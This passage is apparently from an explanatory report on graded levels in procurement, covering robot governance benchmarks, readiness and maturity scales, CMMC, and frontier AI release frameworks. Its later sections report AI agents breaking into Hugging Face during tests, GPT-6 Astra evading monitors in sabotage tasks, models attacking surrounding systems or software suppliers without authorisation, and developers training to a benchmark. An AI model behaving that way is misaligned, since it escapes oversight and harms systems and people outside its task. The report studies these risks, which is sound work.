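- keeps to its rules when sensors or other conditions deteriorate
- recovers safely from failures
- still follows the right rules in a new setting
- copes with changes to its software
- responds promptly when a person intervenes
- keeps a complete record of what it did and who authorised it

In one scenario, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it cannot see. It could look in a cabinet, but the cabinet contains fragile things and opening it requires a supervisor's approval. If the robot opens it anyway and finds the mug, it gets full marks on an ordinary benchmark but loses marks on this one for using an ability without permission.

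The researchers ran four planning programs through 125 scenarios in simulated homes, covering five of the seven dimensions. The overall governance score runs from 0 to 1. The last column comes from the 25 scenarios in which a person told the robot to stop or change what it was doing.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Governance score | Human interventions noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues task success only | 90% | 0.58 | 0% |
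| Writes its own control code | 88% | 0.64 | 56% |
| Picks the most feasible action | 90% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Checks rules before acting | 70% | 0.94 | 100% |

Two of the planners completed all 25 tasks in the intervention scenarios but detected none of the interventions. The rule-checking planner completed 52 per cent of the tasks, which isn't necessarily a fault, because a robot that has been told to stop should not finish its task.

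The rule-checking planner's high score is unsurprising because its permission checker, detector for changed conditions, version checker and log closely match what the benchmark rewards. Two of the others are simplified simulations of published robot designs. The ranking therefore shows that the benchmark can distinguish these programs, but Qin and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that a higher score means fewer incidents in real use.

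The overall score is also an average, so a high score in one area can hide a failure in another. All four planners scored close to 1 for recovery, even though none completed half of the recovery tasks, because trying again rarely broke a rule. The high recovery score helped one planner reach 0.72 overall despite never detecting a human intervention. A gate for human control, of the kind Ando wants, would have stopped that planner whatever its average.

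### Training to the test

In an invented example, BodegaBot's developer trains it on data from real shops, and its score falls only from 98 per cent at R0 to 90 per cent at R1. InventoryAI's developer trains it on the research benchmark, and its score falls from 95 to 54 per cent. A drop as large as InventoryAI's would be a useful warning only if the R1 test was new to the agent.

McGregor and colleagues therefore plan to keep the individual test questions secret, and to tell developers less about the test if their agents are sold as general-purpose. Such a developer might know that the test covers customer service but not that it involves shops and airlines. A good score would then be some evidence that the agent could also handle hotel bookings or a plumber's appointments.

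However, secrecy makes the results harder to check. Qin and colleagues released all 125 scenario configurations, which lets other researchers repeat their experiment but also lets developers train on the scenarios. They hope that scoring several dimensions and including dilemmas in which no action satisfies every rule will make gaming harder, but they expect it to remain a concern.

Buyers have to trust whoever runs a secret test. The working group behind the ladder has included people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which sell the models or agents that such a benchmark would grade. Their expertise is useful, but MLCommons would have to keep the test questions secret from some of its own contributors.

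## Using levels in procurement

Most buyers of robots and AI agents will never run a benchmark themselves. They write a requirement into a tender and leave suppliers to show that they meet it. A level is a convenient way to state that requirement because it fits on one line.

Suppose our retailer wants 200 robots to restock its shops at night, and 30 companies offer one. If the tender requires T3 for that job, perhaps six companies remain, few enough for the retailer to try out all their robots. The level also goes into the contract, so a supplier whose robot falls to T2 after a software update has to fix it or return the money. This shifts the burden of proof from the retailer to the supplier, which has to show that its robot is good enough.

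A common level also avoids duplicate work. If ten retailers each tested all 30 robots, they would run 300 sets of tests. With a level they all trusted, they would need only 30, one for each robot.

These benefits depend on the level predicting something the retailer cares about. Governments have bought weapons, software and security products by level for decades, so there is some evidence on whether levels predict what buyers care about.

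### Technology readiness levels

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) describe how far a technology has come. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* gives a short version of the scale:

| TRL | What people have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Shown a critical function or proof of concept |
| 4 | Validated a component in a laboratory |
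| 5 | Validated the technology at laboratory scale |
| 6 | Validated a pilot-scale prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a full-scale prototype in a relevant environment |
| 8 | Tested and demonstrated the completed system |
| 9 | Operated the system |

A system's technology readiness level (TRL) depends on the environment. The warehouse robot is at TRL 9 behind its fence, but it is below TRL 6 for a busy shop because nobody has tried even a prototype among customers.

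Since 2006, US law has required a senior official to certify that a major weapons programme's technology has worked in a relevant environment, roughly technology readiness level (TRL) 6, before the programme enters full development. The official can waive the requirement. GAO, Congress's auditor, would prefer TRL 7.

The gate exists because one late part holds up all the others. A helicopter programme whose engine isn't ready still has to pay the people designing the rotor and the cockpit. If the engine turns out heavier than planned, those designers have to redo some of their work.

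GAO (2006) reviewed 52 weapons programmes and compared their development costs with the first full estimates. Costs had grown by 34.9 per cent on average in programmes that began with immature technology, and by 4.8 per cent in those that began with mature technology. In the following year's review, the figures were 32.3 and 2.6 per cent.

### Does immature technology cause the overruns?

The gap is large, but several other things could explain part of it.

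A programme to build a new kind of fighter is more likely to start with immature technology than one to build a better truck. The fighter programme would probably overrun by more even with mature technology, because it is a harder project.

The comparison also included few mature programmes. In the second review, only 16 per cent of systems had fully mature technology when development started. If the share was similar among the 52 programmes reviewed the year before, the 4.8 per cent figure is an average across about eight programmes.

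Cost growth also depends on the original estimate. Suppose two programmes each cost $1.35 billion, but one had a budget of $1.3 billion and the other $1 billion. Costs grew by 4 per cent in the first and 35 per cent in the second, although the taxpayer paid the same for both. Officials who are too optimistic about a technology are probably too optimistic about its price. And if a laboratory spent years maturing the technology before the programme began, the cost of that work does not count as growth in the programme's costs.

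Well-run programmes also tend to follow several good practices at once. GAO (2020) found that schedule growth was 30 to 40 percentage points lower in programmes that followed certain design practices, such as releasing at least 90 per cent of the drawings, or testing an integrated prototype, by the critical design review. Managers who do these things probably also insist on mature technology, so studies that compare one practice at a time may attribute to it the effects of the others.

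It is easy to see how immature technology would cause overruns, and the gap is wide, so it probably causes some of them. But a buyer should not expect to save 30 per cent by waiting for TRL 7. A better test of the effect would compare similar programmes that narrowly passed the gate with ones that narrowly missed it and went ahead on a waiver.

### A gate that people walk around

The scale has had less effect on what the Pentagon buys than these figures suggest. GAO (2008) reported that development costs across all major programmes were 27 per cent above first estimates in fiscal year 2000, 33 per cent in 2005 and 40 per cent in 2007. The average delay in delivering a first usable system rose from 16 to 21 months. These overruns and delays are weak evidence about whether the gate works, since most programmes started without fully mature technology anyway.

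Pentagon programmes still rely on immature technology. The Pentagon now has a fast-track route for projects that should produce a prototype or a usable system within two to five years. According to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology. Many were below TRL 6, and some were below TRL 3, which means nobody had yet proved the concept. GAO judged seven of eight current projects to be immature.

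Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that GAO's one overall recommendation this year was for programmes to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed. GAO has given much the same advice for two decades.

A fast track built for mature technology attracts programme managers who want to move quickly, whether or not their technology is mature. Those who decide whether a project qualifies often want it to start. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) sets out five steps for assessing readiness, but a careful assessment helps little if a programme can proceed after a poor result.

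### Capability maturity models

TRLs grade a technology. The capability maturity model grades the company that supplies it. In the 1980s the Pentagon was buying a great deal of late and faulty software, and it funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which looked for a way to tell good suppliers from bad. The institute published its model in 1991, with five levels:

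- *Level 1*: results depend on the skill and effort of individuals.
- *Level 2*: each project has basic planning, tracking and control of changes.
- *Level 3*: the whole organisation follows a defined process.
- *Level 4*: the organisation measures its process and its products.
- *Level 5*: it uses those measurements to keep improving.

To reach a level of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a company has to meet every requirement of that level and of the levels below it, so a single unmet requirement is enough to deny it the level. CMM's successor, CMMI, also has five levels.

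Decent evidence links higher levels to better software. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compares projects at different levels inside one division of the company. Defects per million lines of code, adjusted for programming language, fell from 890 at Level 2 to 411 at Level 3, 205 at Level 4 and 126 at Level 5. Productivity fell by a fifth between Levels 2 and 3, then rose to 2.8 times the Level 2 figure at Level 5. A supplier that has just reached Level 3 may therefore be slower than it was at Level 2.

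Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products that a large technology firm had developed over 12 years. Products developed under more mature processes had fewer defects. These processes took extra effort, but they reduced repair work by more, so total effort and time to completion both fell.

Each of these studies covers a single firm, and Diaz and Sligo were writing about their own employer. The studies also come from a time when many companies were improving their processes because they wanted better software. Companies may have a different motive once a level becomes a condition of bidding. A company that needs a Level 3 certificate before a bidding deadline has more reason to prepare for the appraisal than to change how its programmers work afterwards.

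In 1999 the Pentagon told suppliers of software for its largest programmes to reach Level 3 or an equivalent. Outsourcing firms, many of them in India, also began to advertise Level 5 to corporate customers. Koch's *Bursting the CMM Hype*, published in *CIO* magazine in 2004, reported that some of these firms exaggerated or lied about their ratings.

A supplier could mislead a buyer without lying. A rating covers only the part of the company that the appraisers examined, so a firm could earn Level 5 in one office and staff the customer's project from another. The firm also hired and paid its own lead appraiser.

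In its 2007 guidebook for people who buy from rated suppliers, the Software Engineering Institute warns of findings that some suppliers did not behave as their rating implied, and it advises buyers to look at what the supplier will do on their own project. A buyer could ask which teams the appraisers visited, when they visited, and how many people from those teams will work on the contract. A supplier can answer each question in a few minutes, so a refusal gives the buyer some reason for concern.

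### Common Criteria

Security products have an older and stricter scheme. In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their rules for testing such products into the Common Criteria. A laboratory evaluates a firewall, smart card or operating system, and a national body certifies the result at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

| Level | Official name | What evaluators work from, roughly |
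|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The product and its documents |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design and the developer's test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests, and controls on how the developer works |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design and source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in structured notation, and harder attacks |
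| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A stricter argument that the design is sound, and harder attacks again |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about the design |

The level measures only how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. The supplier sets how much security they check for in a separate document, the security target, which states what the supplier claims the product can resist.

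Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002, about the highest level that ordinary commercial products reached. But the security claims came from a standard profile that assumed friendly, well-managed users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher then at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that such a certificate is little evidence that a computer connected to the internet is secure. The evaluators had checked Windows carefully, but only against these weak threats, and a buyer who saw only "EAL4" could easily have missed that limit.

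The certificates were meant to save suppliers from repeating the evaluation in each country. Under the original agreement, each member accepted the others' certificates up to EAL4. But the requirements were so general that two laboratories could test similar firewalls quite differently and give both an EAL4. Evaluations at that level were also slow and expensive, and a supplier might release a new version before the old one was certified.

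In 2014 the members narrowed the agreement. They now have to accept a certificate only up to EAL2, unless the product meets a *collaborative protection profile*, a shared set of requirements for one type of product. A profile for firewalls, for example, lists what every firewall must do and which tests the laboratory must run, so two firewalls certified against it have at least passed the same tests. The US government had already begun to use such profiles instead of EALs when buying products.

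The change made some evaluations less thorough, since a profile may require less analysis of the source code than EAL4 did. In return, the buyer knows what the tests covered, which seems a good trade for most purchases. The change is harder on companies with a new kind of product, because there is no profile for it until a committee writes one.

High Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) are still used for smart cards, especially in Europe. The products are similar, a small group of experienced laboratories tests them, and everybody expects determined attackers. A general scale can evidently work when its users already agree on what they are testing and which attackers it must resist.

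Nobody seems to have shown that products with higher EALs suffer fewer break-ins. This would be hard to study because the most heavily evaluated products are often the ones the best attackers want to break.

### Cybersecurity levels for defence suppliers

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grades defense suppliers on how well they protect government information. It is the largest recent attempt to use levels in procurement. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that about 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, roughly three-quarters of them small.

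Defense contractors already had to protect sensitive information, but the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that they did not consistently protect it. The next year the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check their compliance, and it simplified the program in 2024 after complaints about cost and complexity.

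| Level | Information the supplier handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

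The official who runs a programme picks the level according to the information involved, and a bidder must hold that level when it wins the contract. Level 2 separates integrity from assurance. A company must meet the same 110 requirements whether it assesses itself or hires an outside firm, and the type of assessment affects only how sure the Pentagon can be that it meets them.

The rollout was due to take three years. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Phase II would have introduced outside assessments from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. Contracts may now include only Level 1 and self-assessed Level 2 requirements, although the government still carries out some checks of its own. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes a companion memo under which contracting officers must also remove the higher requirements from existing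 contracts at the next option period or administrative change.

### Who can afford the certificate

The Pentagon's main reason was the burden on small companies. The SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimates that compliance can cost a small firm a total of up to about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment, and up to about $388,600 if it can assess itself.

If a firm spreads the higher figure over the three years that a certificate lasts and earns a 10 per cent margin, it needs about $2 million of defence sales a year to cover the cost. A firm with $200 million of sales would hardly notice the cost. A level with a large fixed cost therefore favours big suppliers even if small ones are just as secure.

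The two SBA figures also suggest that the outside assessment is not the main expense. If they describe similar firms, a company that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds of the cost. The remaining third is large, but it is less than the cost of the security work, which contractors have been required to do since 2016. *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (Graham, 2026) makes the same argument and blames years of delayed compliance. Graham works for Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, but the SBA figures support the argument.

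There were also too few assessors. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms, and the SBA counts more than 120,000 small businesses that Phase II would have affected. If half of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 217 assessments a year, or nearly one every working day.

GAO warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for this. Officials replied that they could issue waivers. GAO thought frequent waivers could undermine the checking that the programme was meant to do. Four months later the Pentagon in effect waived the outside assessment for everybody.

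SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause. Most respondents were presumably companies that would have had to pay. People whose information might leak had less reason to write in.

### Taking the supplier's word for it

Self-assessment costs little, but it had not worked well, which is why CMMC exists. Self-assessed scores can be far off. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had given itself 104 out of a possible 110 points on the Pentagon's scale for the same 110 requirements. An outside consultant later put its score at minus 142.

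That is a single case, and it came to light because something had gone wrong. But confidence seems to be a poor guide more generally. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two industry surveys from August that reached the conclusion in its title. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell help with compliance, so they have an interest in finding contractors unprepared.

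A company must affirm each year that it still meets the requirements, and the settlement shows that the government can recover money when the claim is untrue. This probably deters lies better than it deters honest mistakes, and many small firms employ nobody who would spot a mistake.

Some contractors want the outside certificate anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin is an assessment firm, so its respondents are probably keener on assessments than most contractors. Large contractors may prefer suppliers that hold the certificate, and it may help a company if someone later questions its self-assessment.

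It is too early to say whether CMMC reduces theft, because Phase I had run for only eight months when the Pentagon stopped the rollout. The official in charge, Kirsten Davies, wants a scheme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time, with good reason. A company that passes in January can connect an unprotected server in February and keep its status. CMMC also still uses a 2020 version of the government's security standard, although a new version came out in 2024.

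*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported in late October that the Defense Department's reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The Cyber AB accredits the assessors and would have little to do without outside assessments. It supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations but defends the private-sector model.

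### Asking for too much

A buyer who is unsure which level to require has good reasons to pick a higher one. Nobody will blame the official who demanded Level 2 if a leak follows, or notice if the requirement kept a good supplier from bidding.

In CMMC, the required level depends on how the government has marked the information, and contractors complain that the marking is inconsistent. If an office stamps "controlled" on the drawing of an ordinary bracket, the machine shop that makes the bracket needs Level 2 and must meet 110 security requirements instead of 15, even though the danger it poses to national security may not have increased.

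The people who choose the level also need to understand it. Programme officials wanted 70 per cent of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year of the launch. By September 2025, two months before the launch, 267 had finished it.

Unnecessary requirements spread down the supply chain. A large contractor with 500 suppliers may find it easier to demand Level 2 from all of them than to work out which ones will see sensitive information. A supplier of cardboard boxes then has to pay for security to protect information it will never receive. Asking large contractors to justify each demand would take a little time, but it would probably help small firms more than lowering the standard for everyone.

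Lowering the standard for all small firms would be risky. An attacker who wants the plans of a missile can steal the right drawing from a workshop that has a copy, instead of from the company that assembles the missile.

### Extending the levels to AI suppliers

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a framework similar to CMMC for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must then write the framework into its contract rules and into CMMC. The framework would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

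ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* calls for security in proportion to the harm that would result if someone stole the technology or tampered with it, which would make the framework a graded scheme, at least in spirit. The framework should also build on existing ones, including CMMC, as far as feasible. CMMC had a timetable when the Act passed. The Pentagon has since suspended its upper levels but still has to extend the scheme.

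A supplier that met this framework would have shown that its model is hard to steal or corrupt, but not that it works. Section 1533 of the same Act comes closer to covering performance. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an assessment framework, due by June 2027, that must include performance standards and testing procedures for AI models as well as security requirements and ethical principles. The framework as described does not have to use levels, so the Pentagon could write one list of pass marks or a different list for each use.

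### Buying AI and robots by level

No public tender or procurement rule from 2025 or 2026 seems to require a particular level on any of the new scales for AI models, AI agents or general-purpose robots. This is probably for the best, since buyers could not yet enforce such a requirement.

A retailer that demanded T3 would have to decide for itself what T3 means in a shop. None of the other new scales seems to offer independently certified results yet. If two bidders both claimed the required level on any of these scales, the retailer would have no neutral way to tell who was right.

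Industrial robots are easier to buy by level, because a tender can name the safety level each function needs. The buyer still has to ask about the complete function, since a "SIL 3" label on one part does not cover the rest.

Until somebody can certify the new levels, the retailer would do better to follow the buyers of firewalls and write down what this type of product has to do. A domain profile for night restocking would already cover the task, the thresholds and the tests. The tender could attach it and also ask for:

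- the number of operating hours behind the supplier's injury rate
- the software version that was tested, and what the supplier will retest after an update
- a record of every time a person had to step in
- the right to stop paying for the robots while they are suspended after a serious injury

This requirement is longer than "T3", and the retailer needs someone who can interpret the answers, but a supplier cannot meet it with a certificate issued for a different job.

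The retailer can also avoid excluding small suppliers by requiring expensive evidence only for the finalists. It could take basic test results from all 30 companies, choose the best three and pay an outside laboratory to test their robots. If a laboratory charges $100,000 a robot, the retailer spends $300,000. If it had required a laboratory report with every bid, the 30 companies would have had to spend $3 million between them, and those that could not afford $100,000 for a one-in-30 chance would have stayed away.

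CMMC also lets a company that falls slightly short of Level 2 hold a conditional status for up to 180 days while it fixes certain gaps. A robot maker whose machine is sound but whose test record is incomplete could win the contract on similar terms, provided the robots stay in the warehouse until the tests are done.

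## Using levels to stage the release of frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models use scales on which a higher level means that the model could do more harm, so the developer has to take stricter precautions. A robot maker bidding for a contract, by contrast, wants the highest level it can get. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on those of biology laboratories, which handle harmless bacteria at biosafety level 1 and Ebola at level 4.

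### The if-then design

These scales are sets of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. It then tests its new models. If one of them has the ability, the developer holds it back until the safeguards are ready.

The test results set the required level, and the safeguards the company has built determine the achieved level. A model passes the gate when the achieved level is at least as high as the required one.

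The gate can come before release, before staff start using the model, or before training continues. A gate before release protects the public from customers who would misuse the model. It does not stop a thief from copying the model's weights or the model from doing damage during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The most dangerous abilities therefore need an earlier gate.

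Conditional promises were easy to agree on at first. Someone who expected dangerous AI within two years and someone who never expected it could both accept them, because the promises required little until a test came back positive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such a framework since Anthropic did. Problems began when models got close to the thresholds.

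### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which were little more than chat programs, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need. The company also committed to pausing development if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

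Anthropic's log of changes to the policy lists some lapses in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so the results may have understated the models' abilities. Another set of tests was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which had to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

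Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it had. The safeguards included filters that checked users' questions and the model's answers, and tighter security around the model's weights. They were meant to stop attackers with fairly modest resources.

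Eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision was minor, but it shows that a company can close the gap between its required and achieved levels by lowering the requirement as well as by improving its security.

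### Thresholds that nobody could call

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a quick test doesn't show that a model would help an amateur get an experiment to work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished.

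The threshold for AI research was similarly hard to apply. A model would reach it if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that threshold. The new threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this definition for the next threshold up.

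The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. That report covers some of what the old threshold would have required, and Anthropic had promised such reports for later models.

Even the new threshold needed a correction, because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the first. This is probably the higher bar, because research also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

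### What version 3 changed

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| Safeguards set in advance | For two levels beyond current capabilities | For the next level only, with no mention of ASL-4 standards |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
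| Automated AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Work towards published safety goals, once a model can double the pace of progress |
| Reporting | A report on each new model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

The ASL-3 safeguards remain in force, so Anthropic has weakened its future commitments but not its current protection. However, it has mostly dropped the system of graded levels, and "ASL-3" now refers to a set of safeguards with no defined level above it.

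Three revisions followed by the end of May 2026. The first clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause. The second allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, to request external reviews of the risk reports. The third revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. The ambiguous thresholds made it hard to convince others, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone, and it cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". It also argues that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead.

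Williams and Freund add a reason related to incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it.

### Was the pause promise worth much?

Some critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise to pause was binding. Since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Others argue that the promise was stronger than the company now suggests. Both groups have less reason to trust its new commitments.

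Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added only a little risk. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks.

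They still have several worries. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while the model goes on sale will not warn people as strongly as a pause would have. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. Anthropic also still sets the goals in its own safety roadmap and judges whether it has met them. By April it had marked two as complete, launching some ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic has to show a risk report to an outside reviewer only if it has heavily redacted the report and the model meets a very high capability threshold.

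The critics are right that a promise gives little protection if a company can withdraw it just as it becomes restrictive. But the old policy did get the ASL-3 filters built. Being honest about a promise's limits also has some value, though perhaps less than Williams and Freund think, because even the least careful developer could use the same argument about competitors.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tiers

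OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Roughly, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and includes exploratory levels for models that might undermine human control. The company also uses alert thresholds, which are deliberately easier to reach. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. An early alert gives engineers time to build safeguards before they need them, which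 seems better than a single threshold that a model may pass between two tests.

The companies' levels do not match. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does not mention cyber operations, which earlier versions kept under assessment but did not make a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the omission and guess that Anthropic considers a cyber catastrophe unlikely. The same hacking ability could therefore put a model at OpenAI's highest level and trigger nothing under Anthropic's policy.

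### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

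OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Some of these flaws were probably in Astra's training data, which made the score less reliable as evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had learned in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

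OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real software without hints. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside tester, got a more mixed result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

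Whether Astra was Critical therefore depended partly on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI described its own successes against one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular and argued that this was not enough. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, and later evidence suggests that this was the right choice.

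### What the rating changed

Because of the rating, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access and required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. Only some staff could use it at first. The rating and the break-in at Hugging Face also delayed training. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in, and it held back one large run until 28 August. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI published in November for research, internal use and release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

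The main change for customers was that, although everyone can buy the model, only vetted defenders can use its most advanced security skills, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

| Share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra completes | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an attack to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker for a security team | 7.4% | 76.9% |

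The two groups use the same model, so the rating describes what Astra can do with its protection removed, which most customers never see. The restrictions also hinder legitimate users. A small company checking whether a flaw in its own website is dangerous gets little help until OpenAI has vetted the company.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so one of the main safeguards got weaker while the required level went up. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

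The evidence on Astra's own behaviour also conflicts. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests gave the models different opportunities for unauthorised attacks, so both results may be correct. By then, OpenAI had added a warning to its system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not prove that the model is reliable elsewhere.

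OpenAI's leadership made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. The company had also chosen the threshold, rated the model and built the safeguards. Outsiders tested parts of this work, but an audit at one of the higher AI Assurance Levels would also have examined leadership's decision.

### The British test

In December, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed its design, and nobody had deliberately added vulnerabilities. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

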